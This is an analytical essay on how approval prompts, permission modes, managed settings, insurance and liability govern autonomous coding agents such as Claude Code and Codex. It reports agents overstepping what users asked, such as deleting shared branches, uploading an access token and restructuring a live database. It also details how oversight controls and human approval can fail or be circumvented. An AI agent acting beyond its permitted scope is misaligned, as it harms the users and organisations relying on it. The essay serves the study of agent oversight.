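# Enterprise controls, liability and insurance as checks on AI agents that run without asking

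## Who decides how often an agent asks for approval

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone has looked at its work. Companies that sell agents therefore usually build in approval prompts, which pause the agent and ask a person to allow or refuse one action.

Many people who use agents find the approval prompts tiresome and turn them off, but other parties have reasons to keep them on. If an agent wipes a customer database, the employee running it may face short-lived trouble, but the employer loses the data, its insurer may receive a claim, and a court may have to decide whether the customers get compensation. These institutions have more to lose, so they might be expected to restore the caution that individual users give up, though this depends on several separate assumptions,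 any of which could fail.

### What a prompt looks like

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, found that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public API.

At first, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed approval by default for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic acknowledged in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and needs permission only to go outside it. The triggers listed in OpenAI's documentation include network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits outside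 the permitted folders and visits to a new website.

Approval prompts tend to be short and can give the user very little information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged people's files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

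Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some errors from the company's internal incident log that an approval prompt might catch. When one user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. In other cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster or tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to agents taking more initiative than the user intended, with no attacker involved.

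### Who sets the frequency

Coding agents generally have a permission mode, the setting for which actions need an approval prompt, and the user normally picks it. GitHub (2026), for instance, offers users of its Copilot agent three levels for each session: Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. Many products have a bypass mode, which skips approval prompts without adding another check. Some limits may still apply in that mode. In Claude Code, rules that forbid particular commands apply in every mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Users can also gradually loosen a stricter mode by clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt or by writing an allow rule, a line in a settings file that approves a whole class of commands in advance.

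The vendor sets the default and can shift many users at once by changing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, an automated permission check in which a model allows or blocks each action in place of a person. In October the company extended the default to most of its Claude apps. Vendors also encourage users to adopt automated checks. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user who wanted to keep approving commands complained that the product kept suggesting its automated check. A staff member replied that the check is safer for most people, who "simply click Run on every command", and that the suggestion could be switched off.

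An organization's administrator can use managed settings to override both the vendor's default and the user's choice. These settings don't always lead to more prompts. Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company requires its staff to keep Codex inside the sandbox, but reduces interruptions by having an automated reviewer handle many of the approvals.

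Buyers, insurers and courts affect how often an agent asks for approval only indirectly, by giving an administrator, a vendor or a user a reason to change a setting. A corporate buyer can make certain settings or records a condition of purchase. An insurer can ask about them before it offers cover, charge more for loose settings, or decline to cover AI losses at all. A court rules after the damage is done, but its rulings on who pays affect how much care is worth taking beforehand.

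### What users do with the prompts

In the August 2026 announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That does suggest people pay more attention to plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and sending one back is an ordinary part of working out what to build. The figures on settings are better evidence of what users prefer, because they record deliberate choices. Even so, the 62% counts both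 people who once silenced a prompt for a trivial command and people who never see a prompt. The share of sessions that start in bypass mode is the clearest of the three numbers. Anthropic published all these figures to justify replacing manual approval, so it had some reason to make manual approval look bad.

Allow rules show a similar pattern. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written one for shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice, since a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

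OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff, who presumably understand the risks better than most. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frustration with prompts drives Codex users to its bypass mode, Full Access. They also found that a "sizable minority" of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had given standing permission for a command that launches another copy of Codex with approvals turned off.

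Research across several products is thinner but has similar findings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who used Claude Code, Copilot, Codex and other agents, then surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee objected that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away.

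*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of file damage, 80 of which involved actions that were approved automatically. Another category, with 31 reports, consisted of cases where the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Because the reports include only cases where damage occurred, they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong.

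Users seem to let agents run without asking more often as they gain experience. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions. Part of the rise may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts but took a while to find the setting, and people who stay for 750 sessions may differ from those who leave. Still, a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful over time.

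However, over the same span of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) in which users interrupted Claude Code to stop or redirect it rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch and intervene instead of approving actions in advance. That is plausible, although people can only interrupt an action that is slow enough for them to notice. And in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred a prompt each time.

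Outside software, the stated preference for prompts is even stronger. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 35 first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, the same people approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond what the task required. Choosing "ask" is easy because it postpones the decision. This agent took only 18 actions, whereas a coding agent can ask for approval hundreds of times in a session.

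Users object to frequent, uninformative prompts about commands that will almost certainly do no harm, but many still want limits on agents. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% wanted finer control over what an agent may touch and 57.9% wanted lasting records of what it had done. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so as not to have to pay attention all the time.

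### When a prompt is worth its cost

Turning off such prompts need not be careless. Each one costs a little, and once in a long while one of them prevents a large loss. For whoever decides on the setting, asking pays when

s × p × d × L > c

Here s is the decider's share of the loss, p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the person at the prompt catches it, L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost of the interruption. The left side is the loss the decider can expect to avoid by having the agent ask once.

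Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 10,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $20,000, people catch six in ten harmful actions when asked for approval, and each prompt costs 50 cents in interruption. Each prompt then avoids an expected loss of 0.0001 × 0.6 × $20,000, or $1.20, across everyone affected. Whether a prompt is worth 50 cents to whoever decides how often the agent asks depends on how much of that $1.20 loss they would bear.

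| Who decides | Share of the loss | Expected saving per prompt | Saving minus cost | Asking pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that bears the whole loss | 100% | $1.20 | +$0.70 | 1 in 24,000 |
| Insured company | 20% | $0.24 | −$0.26 | 1 in 4,800 |
| User | 5% | $0.06 | −$0.44 | 1 in 1,200 |

A company that bears the whole loss is better off having its agents ask for approval, but a user who bears 5% of it is not. Employees rarely pay for the damage themselves, so the 5% represents embarrassment, an evening of repairs and perhaps some risk to their job. An insured company keeps a fifth of the loss, through its deductible and whatever the policy leaves out, and pays the same premium whatever its approval settings. Its stake is four times the user's, but it is still better off not having its agents ask. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when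 someone else bears the loss. A premium that depended on the settings would change the result. The insurer saves 96 cents each time an agent asks, and the company would go back to asking if more than 26 cents of that came off its premium.

The last column of the table shows that the company and its employee disagree only about actions of intermediate risk. Even the user wants a prompt before an action with a one-in-500 chance of a $20,000 loss, and nobody wants one when the chance is one in 100,000. This fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A company that had its agents ask only about the riskiest actions would therefore meet less resistance, and the prompts would be few. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions were irreversible.

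The example's value of 0.6 for d is close to the result of Yan's experiment, in which participants who approved every action one by one blocked 59.6% of the overreach. But seven of the 18 actions in that simulated day were out of bounds, far more than in real work, and people stay more watchful when they keep finding problems. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the figure was only 13.6%. The same participants in Yan's experiment spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, which comes to 13 cents at $60 an hour. Setting c at 50 cents therefore leaves some room for lost concentration and the time the agent sits idle. If the user has gone to lunch, a single prompt may cost far more.

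The chance of harm is the hardest number to estimate. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 720 would have produced a prompt under manual approval. The automated reviewer refused seven of the 720, or about one in a hundred. That is well above the example's one in 10,000, but a refusal doesn't mean the action would have caused a $20,000 loss, and in four of the seven cases the agent went on by a safer route. The example may be too favorable to asking, since it implies that someone who sees 100 prompts a day would face a $20,000 accident every 100 working days. If real accidents are rarer or less costly than that, even a company that bears the whole loss should want fewer prompts.

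The rule also assumes that the decider bears the whole cost of an interruption. An employee who felt only a tenth of that cost, because the employer pays for the lost time, would weigh five cents against a saving of six and leave the prompts on. The habits described above suggest that users feel interruptions much more keenly than that. The decision also depends on the product of s and L, not on the share alone. A hobbyist who would bear all of a $500 loss has less at stake than an employee who would bear 5% of a $20,000 loss. This may be why 30.8% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues said that they are more careful at work than on personal projects, where any damage is entirely their own.

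The rule compares a prompt with no check at all, but vendors now also offer automated checks. OpenAI's automated reviewer refused 90.3% of the test cases in which an agent overreached. If an automated check already stops nine in ten harmful actions, and people catch the rest no better than before, adding a prompt saves the fully exposed company 12 cents, and no one in the table should ask. An institution that wants more caution may therefore do better to require an automated check or a sandbox than to require prompts.

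### The claim in four premises

The claim that institutions reliably offset users' preference for uninterrupted agents depends on four conditions. If any one of them is false, the claim is false too, at least for the agents affected.

1. **Institutions bear more of the loss than users do.** This concerns s in the rule. Contracts, insurance and the law of liability all move losses around, and as the insured company shows, a larger share than the user's may still be too small to change the decision.
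2. **Institutions can impose more caution.** There must be settings, contract terms or policy conditions that users cannot simply undo, and these must reach the agents that people actually run.
3. **Institutions do impose it over most agent use.** An administrator may have the power to lock a setting and leave it open, or may use the power to reduce prompts. Freelancers and hobbyists have no administrator at all.
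4. **What institutions impose reduces losses.** A compulsory prompt that people click through without reading has a d close to zero. It still costs 50 cents.

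## How organizations lock an agent's permission settings

Claude Code has the kind of settings premise 2 requires. An administrator can list actions that always need an approval prompt, and users cannot override this in their own settings. Requiring a prompt for every other action takes a combination of several settings. Both controls work only if the policy reaches the computer or account where the agent runs, which doesn't always happen.

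### Which setting takes priority

Claude Code reads settings from several places, and these can conflict. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks them, with the highest first:

1. managed settings, which come from the organization
2. settings given on the command line, which last for one session
3. the user's own settings for one project
4. settings shared by everyone working on that project
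5. the user's own settings for all projects

When a setting takes a single value, Claude Code uses the one from the highest level that sets it. Suppose a team's shared file starts every session in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A developer who doesn't want to approve each edit can set a looser starting mode in their own file for that project, which overrides the team's file. But if the organization sets Manual mode in its managed settings, the developer's file no longer affects how sessions start.

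Permission rules work differently because they come in lists. Besides allow rules, there are ask rules, which require a prompt, and deny rules, which forbid an action. Claude Code combines the lists from every level, then checks deny, ask and allow rules in that order. Anthropic explains that the first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. A user therefore can't override the organization's ask rule with an allow rule for the same command. Unless an administrator has prevented it, the user can still add allow rules for commands that the organization's rules don't cover.

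Users can sometimes override the organization's settings, but only with stricter ones. A user's deny rule normally blocks an action even if the organization allows it. Anthropic also lists a few settings for which the stricter value applies, whoever set it. For instance, users can stop Claude's file tools from reading anything outside their working folders, even if the managed settings permit it. They can also make auto mode check shell commands that an allow rule would otherwise let run unchecked.

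### How the settings reach users

An administrator can deliver managed settings from Anthropic's server or store them on each computer. Server delivery requires a Team or Enterprise plan. An owner of the company's account edits the policy in a web console, and Claude Code downloads it at startup and checks for changes every hour. According to Anthropic's page on managed settings, each group of users on an Enterprise plan can have its own policy, but the page on server delivery still lists this as unsupported.

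A company can store the settings on its computers by using device-management software, which configures all its machines from one place, or by copying a file into a system folder. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, a change made through device management can take up to 30 minutes to reach a running session. Claude Code reloads a settings file whenever the file changes.

Settings stored by device management are harder to tamper with because changing them takes administrator rights on the computer. Anthropic describes server-managed settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary" and recommends device management to companies that need stronger enforcement. However, settings on a laptop don't apply to sessions that run in the cloud, so a company whose developers work in both places may need both kinds of settings.

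With server delivery, the first Claude Code session on a computer may begin before the policy arrives, and if the download fails, the session normally continues without the server's policy. Later sessions start with a saved copy. An administrator can make Claude Code exit unless it has just downloaded the policy, but then nobody can start a session while the server is unreachable. This requirement must already be set on the computer to cover the first session.

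Some settings from the server, such as those that run a script on the user's computer, need the user's consent in an interactive session. Claude Code closes if the user refuses, so users can't opt out of the policy this way.

Companies that use both routes can lose restrictions by accident. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked source that contains any policy, and the server ranks above the computer. Suppose a security team stores a ban on bypass mode on every laptop, and another team later chooses a default model in the web console. The console's policy replaces the one on the laptops, and the ban isn't among the settings Anthropic lists as carrying over. Claude Code gives no warning, although its status command shows which source it skipped. Administrators can avoid this by setting Claude Code to merge the sources, so the strictest version of each lock applies.

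Other mistakes are less dangerous. If an administrator enters an invalid value for a lock, recent versions of Claude Code treat the lock as on. If Claude Code can't read the list of forbidden actions, it also withholds the organization's allow rules, so that it never applies the permissions without their accompanying restrictions. A policy file with broken syntax stops Claude Code from starting. Older versions lack some of these protections, so administrators may want to set a minimum version, though that doesn't end sessions already running.

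### Five kinds of control

An administrator who wants more caution can do five different things, only one of which directly requires a prompt.

| Control | Setting in Claude Code | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Require a prompt for an action | `ask` rule | Approve or refuse the action each time |
| Forbid an action | `deny` rule | Carry out the action personally, without the agent |
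| Forbid bypass mode | `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Use any other mode, including auto mode |
| Forbid the automated permission check | `disableAutoMode` | Use any other mode, including bypass mode |
| Set a default mode | `defaultMode` | Switch to any mode that the organization has not forbidden |

According to Anthropic, ask rules produce a prompt in every mode, even those that would otherwise approve the action, such as bypass mode. Claude Code usually refuses the action if nobody is there to answer, so an ask rule has much the same effect as a ban when an agent runs unattended. Organizations can also require prompts for connectors, which link Claude to outside services. Anthropic notes that where this requirement applies in Claude Code, users' allow rules for the connector have no effect.

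In Claude Code, a very broad ask rule can be weaker than a narrow one. When sandboxing is on, a rule covering all shell commands normally doesn't produce a prompt for commands that run inside the sandbox, because Claude Code treats the sandbox as a substitute for the prompt. A rule for a particular command, such as `git push`, still produces one. This default is reasonable if the aim is to prevent damage, but it may surprise a company that has promised a customer that a person approves every command.

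A script can also answer some permission prompts in place of a person. Claude Code users can attach hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in a session, and install extensions called mods. On a computer with managed settings, mods can't override the ask and deny rules by default, but certain hooks can still answer a prompt. An organization that needs a person to see every request therefore has to control hooks as well, which Anthropic says managed settings can do.

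Deny rules take the decision away from the user. For shell commands, deny and ask rules match the text of the command. They catch the form Claude usually writes, but Anthropic cautions that they are not a security boundary around the program itself. It recommends sandboxing, which the operating system enforces, for limits that hold however a command is worded.

Ask and deny rules still apply in bypass mode, so forbidding that mode mainly matters for actions the administrator didn't think to list. GitHub added a control over Copilot's bypass mode on June 17, 2026. Forbidding bypass mode doesn't necessarily bring approval prompts back, however. In Claude Code, a user who can't use bypass mode can still turn on auto mode.

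Forbidding auto mode alone could make things worse, because users who dislike prompts would lose a mode that includes a check and keep one that doesn't. An organization that wants people to make the decisions needs to forbid both modes. Even then, users can choose acceptEdits, a mode that approves file edits and some common file commands, including deletion, inside their working folders. An administrator would need ask rules to keep prompts for those actions.

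Banning bypass mode also does little if users write broad allow rules, as the OpenAI staff who pre-approved Python commands did. In Claude Code, administrators can address this by turning on the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then ignores the permission rules in users' and projects' settings files, hides the "don't ask again" choices on prompts and stops saving new rules.

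A default mode is the weakest of the five controls, because users can change the mode for a session at any time. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.283 auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan, including Enterprise, for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. An organization that wants its staff to start with manual approval now has to choose that setting. The exception is organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, though users can still switch to auto mode or bypass mode if nothing else forbids it.

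Anthropic also builds a few permission prompts into Claude Code, whatever settings the organization chooses. The main one appears when a command would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In a terminal, Claude Code asks about these deletions even in bypass mode, and refuses to run them if nobody responds within two minutes. Users can turn this prompt off for bypass mode, so an organization that wants to be sure it appears can add its own ask rule for deletions.

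### A worked example

This managed settings file uses four of the five controls and leaves auto mode available:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "default",
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(terraform destroy *)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

The `defaultMode` line starts sessions in Manual mode, which is named "default" in settings files. "Bash" refers to shell commands, and the asterisk stands for any further text. The ask rule covers `git push`, which sends code changes to a shared server, and the deny rule covers `terraform destroy`, which deletes cloud infrastructure. The last two settings forbid bypass mode and make Claude Code ignore permission rules in users' own files.

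Suppose the agent tries to run three commands, with sandboxing off and no hooks or mods installed:

| Command | Matching rule | Result in Manual mode | Result in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git push origin main` | ask | Prompt | Prompt |
| `terraform destroy` | deny | Blocked | Blocked |
| `python3 setup.py` | none | Prompt | Automated check decides |

Claude Code finds no deny rule matching `git push origin main`, then stops at the ask rule and prompts the developer, even in auto mode. Without the ask rule, auto mode would normally let the agent push changes to the project it is working on without asking. An allow rule for `git push` in the developer's own file would make no difference, because Claude Code ignores that file's permission rules here and an ask rule would take priority anyway.

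The deny rule blocks `terraform destroy` without asking the developer. Auto mode would normally block this command too, but Anthropic says users can clear some of auto mode's blocks by telling Claude exactly which action they approve. Such approval doesn't override a deny rule. If the company wants to delete the infrastructure, someone has to run the command personally or ask the administrator to change the policy.

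No rule covers `python3 setup.py`, so the result depends on the mode. In Manual mode the developer gets a prompt, which has no "don't ask again" option because of the last line in the file. If the developer had previously approved all Python commands, that approval would no longer count. But the developer can switch to auto mode, where a model decides whether to run the script.

An administrator who wants a person to decide about the script as well could add `"disableAutoMode": "disable"`. Sessions that would have started in auto mode would then start in Manual mode, and recent versions would also take running sessions out of auto mode when the change arrived. But developers would get a prompt for every unlisted command that Claude Code doesn't recognize as read-only. The administrator could reduce the number of prompts by adding allow rules for safe commands, such as the project's test command.

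### How the same settings can reduce prompts

Administrators can set everyone's default to auto mode, as Garner Health did, or even to bypass mode. Claude Code ignores both defaults when they come from a project's settings files, which prevents a downloaded project from loosening the user's permissions. Anthropic confirms, however, that Claude Code accepts them from managed settings. A managed default also overrides a user's saved preference for Manual mode, though the user can switch back in each session.

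The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, they normally see a warning and must accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. An organization can record that acceptance in its managed settings, so its staff never see the warning.

Allow rules in managed settings approve commands for everyone in advance. They can remove prompts that some users want when combined with the `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` lock. If a developer's personal settings require a prompt before every `git push`, but the organization allows that command and turns on the lock, Claude Code ignores the developer's rule and pushes without asking. The developer can still add restrictions, but only for one session at a time. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to copy any ask and deny rules they rely on into the managed settings before turning on the lock.

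Administrators can also list the code repositories, storage and websites that the organization trusts, so that auto mode's automated check stops blocking routine work with them. This may be a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it means that knowing a company uses managed settings reveals little about how often its agents ask for approval.

### Where the settings do not reach

Neither delivery route covers every product. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs on Claude Code but doesn't download Claude Code's server-managed settings, even when the user signs in with a company account. The table, based on Anthropic's documentation, shows which policies reach a session depending on where it runs.

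| Where the agent runs | Policy stored on the user's computer | Policy from Anthropic's server |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal, code editor or desktop app | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | No | Yes |
| Cowork directly on the user's computer | Yes | No |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine on the user's computer | No | No |
| Cowork in Anthropic's cloud | No | No |

A company that manages Claude Code entirely through the web console would therefore have no permission rules from that source in Cowork. This gap seems easy to miss, since Cowork users may work in different departments from the developers the company wrote the policy for. The virtual machine separates the agent from the rest of the computer, including the policy stored there.

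Even when a policy reaches Cowork, it can have different effects there. A managed deny rule covering all shell commands also stops Cowork from running them, but allow rules for shell commands don't carry over. The lock on users' permission rules removes Cowork's automatic permission to save files in the user's connected folder. In sessions set to ask before edits, Cowork can't show the resulting prompt, so it blocks the edit. An administrator who meant to require approval would instead stop the agent from saving its work until they added an allow rule for the folder.

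The server sends each session the policy of the organization that owns the login or key the session uses, so an employee who signs in with a personal account doesn't receive the company's policy. A company can require people to sign in to its own organization on computers it manages, and it can restrict access to other organizations' accounts on its network. According to Anthropic, keys from its developer console belong to a separate organization from the company's Team or Enterprise account, so automated jobs that use those keys don't receive that account's policy. To cover these jobs, the company can put a settings file on the machine that runs them.

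Companies that use Claude through another provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, don't get server-managed settings from Anthropic's console. They can instead store the policy on each computer or deliver it through their own gateway, a server between their users and the model.

Locks on an agent's settings are weakest on computers that the company doesn't manage. According to Anthropic, users of these computers can get around server-managed settings without administrator rights. On managed computers, users with administrator rights can change the stored policy, although device-management software can restore it on a schedule. The strength of the locks therefore depends partly on decisions the company made for other reasons, such as whether to let contractors use their own laptops or give developers administrator rights.

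Managed settings for Claude Code have no effect on other vendors' agents, or on tools that connect to Claude directly. A company whose developers use Claude Code, Copilot and Codex has to set and maintain a separate policy for each.

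## Whether human approval stops harmful actions

An ask rule reduces losses only if the person who answers the prompt refuses harmful actions. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people refused about one in seven dangerous commands.

### Approval without examination

A company's logs can show who approved an action and when, but not whether that person read the command or understood what it would affect. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people tend to lump together as "oversight", and clicking "approve" is poor evidence of any of them: how carefully people think they checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and fixed the problem.

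In one experiment, 36 participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied tests didn't detect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

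Reviewing finished code differs from answering a permission prompt, so these rates don't carry over directly. But the confidence ratings suggest that a company would learn little by having staff tick a box to confirm they had checked.

Giving reviewers a better display may not solve this either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. Only 12 people took part in the test.

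### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

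Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the rest of this table follows from them:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate stayed flat.

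This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Salerno and colleagues suggest that people can also keep approving out of habit or pressure to keep moving, so a long run of approvals doesn't necessarily mean that they have come to trust the agent.

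The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the project, and they didn't know the project well enough to notice when a command was out of place. Both probably lowered their catch rate. But people who know they're being evaluated tend to take more care, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real dangerous commands often look routine.

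Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. The published results don't include how many harmless commands each side refused, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Auto mode is unlikely to have won that way, because in an earlier Anthropic test it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. In the same test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of those 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people working on their own projects do catch some of these actions.

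### Why other studies find higher catch rates

Reviewers have done much better in other tests. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the developer of a browser game reported on more than 40,000 plays in which people had limited time to approve or deny an agent's commands. Players caught about two thirds of the threats. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), volunteers judged requests from an office agent. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

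| Test | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Yan's simulated day, every action approved by hand | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | 66% |

The tests differ most obviously in how often something was wrong. The game's players also knew they were looking for threats. An employee who sees one dangerous command in several thousand has much less reason to stay alert, so Anthropic's figure is probably the closest of the four to ordinary work, despite its flaws.

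People who have no reason to expect trouble can be even worse at noticing it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. However, participants were relying on the agent's work in general, and many never had a single suspicious command to judge.

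Players of the game missed some kinds of harmful commands more often than others. They let through 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading a file of passwords. They approved `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project, 64.7% of the time, even though the log above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside server. They also blocked many harmless commands. For example, 45% refused a routine command that deletes old build files. About a fifth of players caught every threat and blocked at most 20% of safe commands.

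### The example with a measured catch rate

The example in the first section assumed that people catch six in ten harmful actions. It also assumed that one action in 10,000 is harmful, that a harmful action causes a $20,000 loss, and that each interruption costs 50 cents. Under those assumptions, a company that bore the whole loss gained an average of 70 cents each time its agent asked. The table shows how that gain changes with Anthropic's figures.

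| Catch rate | Loss avoided per prompt | Minus the 50-cent cost | Asking pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (original example) | $1.20 | +$0.70 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 17% (early in a session) | $0.34 | −$0.16 | 1 in 6,800 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $0.27 | −$0.23 | 1 in 5,400 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $0.10 | −$0.40 | 1 in 2,000 |

At 13.6%, even a company that bears the whole loss would be better off if its agents didn't ask about every action. An insured company that bears a fifth of the loss would gain about five cents from each approval prompt, which would cost it 50 cents.

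The 50-cent cost may be too high, though. Approving by reflex is ineffective, but it takes only two seconds, or about three cents of working time at $60 an hour. A prompt worth 27 cents would easily cover that. The case against asking every time is therefore strongest when prompts break people's concentration or leave the agent idle.

The rule also leaves out the effect of each prompt on later ones. For an action with a one-in-100 chance of causing the $20,000 loss, a prompt is worth $34 at the catch rate from early in a session, but only $10 at the rate after 50 prompts. If fatigue explains the drop, a company that makes its staff approve routine commands loses much of the benefit of the few prompts that matter.

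In the same example, auto mode's 89% catch rate would avoid $1.78 of expected loss per action. Adding a prompt for everything auto mode allowed would then save only about one cent per prompt, because the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. The first section's estimate of the saving from a prompt behind an automated check was 12 cents, on the assumption that people would catch the remaining harmful actions as often as any others.

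### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity Anthropic tested.

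Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. But they are a selected group, which could explain much of the gap. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the percentages above would mean 6.3 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 7.2 with auto mode, reversing the ranking. Ruling this out would require knowing how often each kind of session gets flagged.

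Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison. Those who keep manual approval may do so because they work on live systems, where the same mistake does more damage. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Manual approval could also look safer than it is, if careful people prefer it and would have had fewer accidents in any mode.

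In sessions with manual approval, the user may not have seen the harmful action. Manual mode obeys users' broadest allow rules, which auto mode sets aside, so some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that never produced a prompt. That harm would still count against manual approval as people use it, but the result might not hold for a company that locked users' allow rules.

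In Anthropic's earlier test, auto mode's most common mistake was to treat a vague request as permission for a dangerous action. If the grading model shared that tendency, it would have classed some of auto mode's failures as actions the user had asked for and left them out of the 2.4%.

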